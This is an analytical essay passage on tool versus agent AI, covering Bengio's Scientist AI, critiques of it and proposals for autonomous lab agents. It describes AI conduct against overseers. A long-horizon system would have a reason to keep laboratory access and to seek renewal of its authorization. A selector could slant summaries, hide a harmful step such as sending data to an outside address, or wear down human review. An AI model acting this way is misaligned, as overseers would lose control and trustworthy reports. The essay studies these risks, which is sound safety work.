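The old dispute over tools and agents is largely about how much the user contributes. Karnofsky held that a tool displays its options and the user acts, so the aims remain the user's. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes his argument that programmers could set nearly all software to display its best option instead of carrying it out. He conceded that one could fit a utility function to Google Maps, as to any set of actions, but said that describing a program in tool mode as wanting something is a category error.

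*Tools versus agents* gives an example that shows the appeal of leaving the choice of plan to a person. An AI asked to prevent human suffering comes up with two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first plan, but a person who read both would know to reject it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the danger is already present in the search for good plans, which tools and agents share. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, he wrote that a sufficiently advanced "tool" that failed would be "mostly indistinguishable" from a failed agent. He thought getting the mathematics right would be about as hard for either, though he didn't deny that one might be somewhat safer than the other.

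Yudkowsky also argued that displaying a plan is harder than it sounds, because the software has to select what to mention from everything it has calculated. If it selects the description by predicting how the reader will respond, it is optimizing the reader's beliefs as well as the plan. Gwern's essay includes a related point from the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong that a summary may omit a plan's main drawback or present the plan in the most attractive light.

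For experiments, much depends on whether the person reading the proposal can judge it. If the selector's top choice is to break into another laboratory's computers, the search has gone wrong, as Yudkowsky feared. But a person can read that proposal and refuse, as Karnofsky expected. The same person would probably approve a 400-step protocol in which one step sends data to an outside address. With A, B and C, the software can print "B, 0.531 bits" from a fixed template, so it has no description to optimize.

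In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the usual picture of advanced AI as a single rational agent, which researchers had adapted from an idealized model of human decision makers. He proposed a picture of many AI services, each performing a bounded task. A laboratory might use one service to forecast results, another to rank experiments and a third to check safety, while people decide what they want done. The running example shows a limit of this approach, because the forecasting and ranking services become goal-directed once someone connects them. But a bounded task has an end, so the services stop pursuing an answer once the laboratory has it.

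LawZero now says it is concerned about uncontrolled or dangerous agency in systems capable of serious harm, rather than agency as such, and it accepts agency that engineers have put in auditable code. In 2026, Wiblin suggested that the Scientist AI was more compatible with agency than people had realized. Bengio agreed and partly blamed his own presentations, which had focused on predictors without hidden goals. LawZero's position is easier to defend than the claim that the whole system has no goals. But "the human" could then mean either the programmer who wrote the selection rule or the scientist who asks the question, and the two may never have met.

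### Objections to the Scientist AI

In a summary of their 2025 paper posted on the forum LessWrong, Bengio and colleagues called for technical guardrails, security measures and laws to keep users from turning the system into an agent. A commenter, raymond d, objected that the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems.

Another participant replied that a lot depends on how people train the model. Training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent if it rewards outcomes, measures them over a long period, gives rapid feedback, and has the model's outputs pass through more of the world before they affect the result. Training a system on a company's stock price would be near the dangerous end of this range, while training it on its outputs alone would be near the safe end. Someone could still build a loop around a model from the safe end, but they could also choose not to,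 which is an important difference.

In response, raymond d agreed that this was a spectrum and that the proposals probably do reduce agency, but doubted that people could always choose not to build an agent. Whenever an oracle's outputs affect the world in some consistent way, people may build a kind of agent by accident, even without a feedback loop. A laboratory whose staff always run the top-ranked experiment would fit this description.

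The point about training is a good defense of the predictor but a weaker one of the joined system, where the laboratory has already built the loop because it wants experiments. A commenter also raised the possibility that a less agentic design would need more computing power to reach the same ability, and that the extra computing power would bring back some agency. The commenter thought it might take experiments to find out.

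Other critics on LessWrong pointed out that an honest answer to how to cure cancer might include building an AI agent. The aim would be the questioner's, but anyone who followed the plan would create another system that might have aims of its own. Bengio and colleagues had recognized a similar danger in requests for plans: sampling from plans that are likely to succeed could mimic reward maximization, and the system could turn to loopholes if a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules. They proposed that the guardrail reject contradictory or very improbable requests, or refer them to people. The selector's questions are much narrower, such as whether B will come out positive, so it avoids most of this problem if each experiment on its list is short and specific.

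One critic also argued that a system that never acts can't work out what causes what, because passive data can't distinguish causation from correlation without further assumptions. Existing data include many records of experiments, which weakens the objection. The Scientist AI research cycle also addresses the objection by adding new experiments. But it needs a selector to choose them, so the more a laboratory needs new experiments, the less safety it gets from the predictor's lack of goals.

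*Annotated reply to Bengio's AI Scientists*, which responds to an earlier version of the proposal, objects to leaving the goals with people, because a tool can do a lot of harm in the hands of someone with poor ethics. The author isn't sure whether tools or agents would be better but leans toward agents, on the principle that a decision maker should have "skin in the game." Misuse is a real drawback of the tool approach. But an agent that reliably refused bad requests would need good values, and nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI good values, which is a large part of the case for the Scientist AI.

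### How long people stay in the loop

Even if the aims are the scientist's at first, competition may push the scientist out of the loop. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* bases its economic argument on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain from speeding up one of its steps. If people take up a share h of the time in each cycle, removing them can make the cycle at most

1/(1 − h)

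times as fast. A trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay could double its speed by removing the overseer.

The pressure to remove human review depends on how fast the experiments are, and it will grow as laboratories automate them. If each experiment takes a week and each review takes an hour, removing the review would save only 0.6% of the time. But the robot scientist Adam could set up 1,000 experiments a day, while a person who spent five minutes on each could check only 96 in an eight-hour day. Reviewing every experiment would cut Adam's output by about 90%.

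People may also stay involved without contributing much. The essay describes "advanced chess," in which people play with a computer's help. At first the players chose most of the moves themselves, but later they mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. The essay also cites signs that operational pressure was turning the overseers of US military drones into rubber stamps. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described a similar progression in office software. The administrator first writes a program that answers a question and, once the answers are reliable, lets it act with as little human input as possible.

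Each step toward less review can be reasonable. Suppose a reviewer has read 1,000 proposals and found none of them dangerous. By Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate, the chance that the next one is dangerous is 1 in 1,002. At five minutes per proposal, a reviewer would need about 84 hours on average to catch one dangerous proposal, and a manager might fairly decide to stop the reviews. But the estimate holds only if future proposals resemble past ones. After the laboratory installs a better predictor or expands the candidate list, they may not, and the reviewer should restart the count from zero.

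A reviewer who rejects one proposal in 1,000 contributes about 0.01 bits of information to each decision, compared with 43 bits from a selector that chooses among 10 trillion settings. That one rejection could still prevent a disaster, so requiring human approval can be a valuable safety measure even when software does nearly all the choosing. A laboratory could test whether reviewers are reading the proposals by occasionally inserting one that any careful reader would reject.

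The essay also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because choosing what to learn from is an action, and it lists optimal experiment design as an example. An agent can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it can learn when acting doesn't help. For a laboratory, this is a good argument for adding a selector but not for removing the people, because experiment B is just as informative whether a robot or a technician runs it.

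### Systems that manage their own goals

People run the experiments in the Scientist AI cycle, but other researchers want AI to take over the whole process. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, describe a progression in which AI starts as an oracle that answers questions (Level 1). It then becomes an assistant that carries out a task and returns control to the scientist (Level 2), and later an autonomous partner (Level 3). They write the Level 3 objective as

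maximize E[Σ γᵗ · I(Hₜ)]

where I(Hₜ) is the information gained about the current hypotheses at step t, and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later steps count. The sum has no last step, and the system's own actions can change the set of hypotheses.

| What someone has to supply | Scientist AI cycle | Level 3 system |
|---|---|---|
| Question | People | People set a broad direction, and the system pursues subgoals |
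| Hypotheses | Software | Software, which keeps revising them |
| Candidate experiments | A trained generator | The system |
| Limits on harm | A guardrail with a threshold | Limits that people include in the goals |
| Permission | People, who run each experiment | People check the reasoning and results, and step in if needed |
| Decision to stop | People, by running no more experiments | People, though the objective has no end point |

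In the Scientist AI cycle, software already supplies the hypotheses and the candidates. The aims remain human mainly because people ask the question, run the experiments and can stop.

The endless sum makes laboratory access far more valuable. Suppose γ is 0.99 and new hypotheses keep appearing, so that the system can learn 1 bit at every step. The discounted total is then 100 bits, and the system would lose 99 of them if it lost access after the first step. If it only had to distinguish H1 from H2, losing access after one run of B would reduce the total by less than half a bit. If a laboratory gave the Level 3 system a different research direction, the system would run different experiments but would still have a reason to keep the laboratory open.

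In *Embodied Science*, Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose laboratory agents that can "manage goals over extended horizons" within explicit safety constraints. These agents would keep a memory from one research cycle to the next and complete many cycles with minimal human intervention. Bengio and colleagues kept memory out of the Scientist AI because they feared that a persistent state could hold hidden goals. Zhuang and colleagues treat memory as essential, since a system that forgets each experiment can't carry out a long investigation.

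Most current systems fall well short of this. Wei and colleagues give Robin and AI co-scientist as examples of Level 3, but Zhuang and colleagues class both as systems that reason without a laboratory and leave people to evaluate their hypotheses. Robotic laboratories such as A-Lab and RoboChem run long series of experiments, but mostly by adjusting settings toward an objective someone has already defined. In these examples, people still supply either the testing or the objective.

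A laboratory that wants a long-running system could let people decide when to stop it by making the system's authorization expire after a fixed number of experiments, unless the scientist who asked the question renews it. The work would then end by default once nobody wanted the answer. This would have few drawbacks with a one-step rule. A system with a long horizon would have a reason to seek renewal, so the scientist shouldn't rely only on the system's account of how much remains to be learned.
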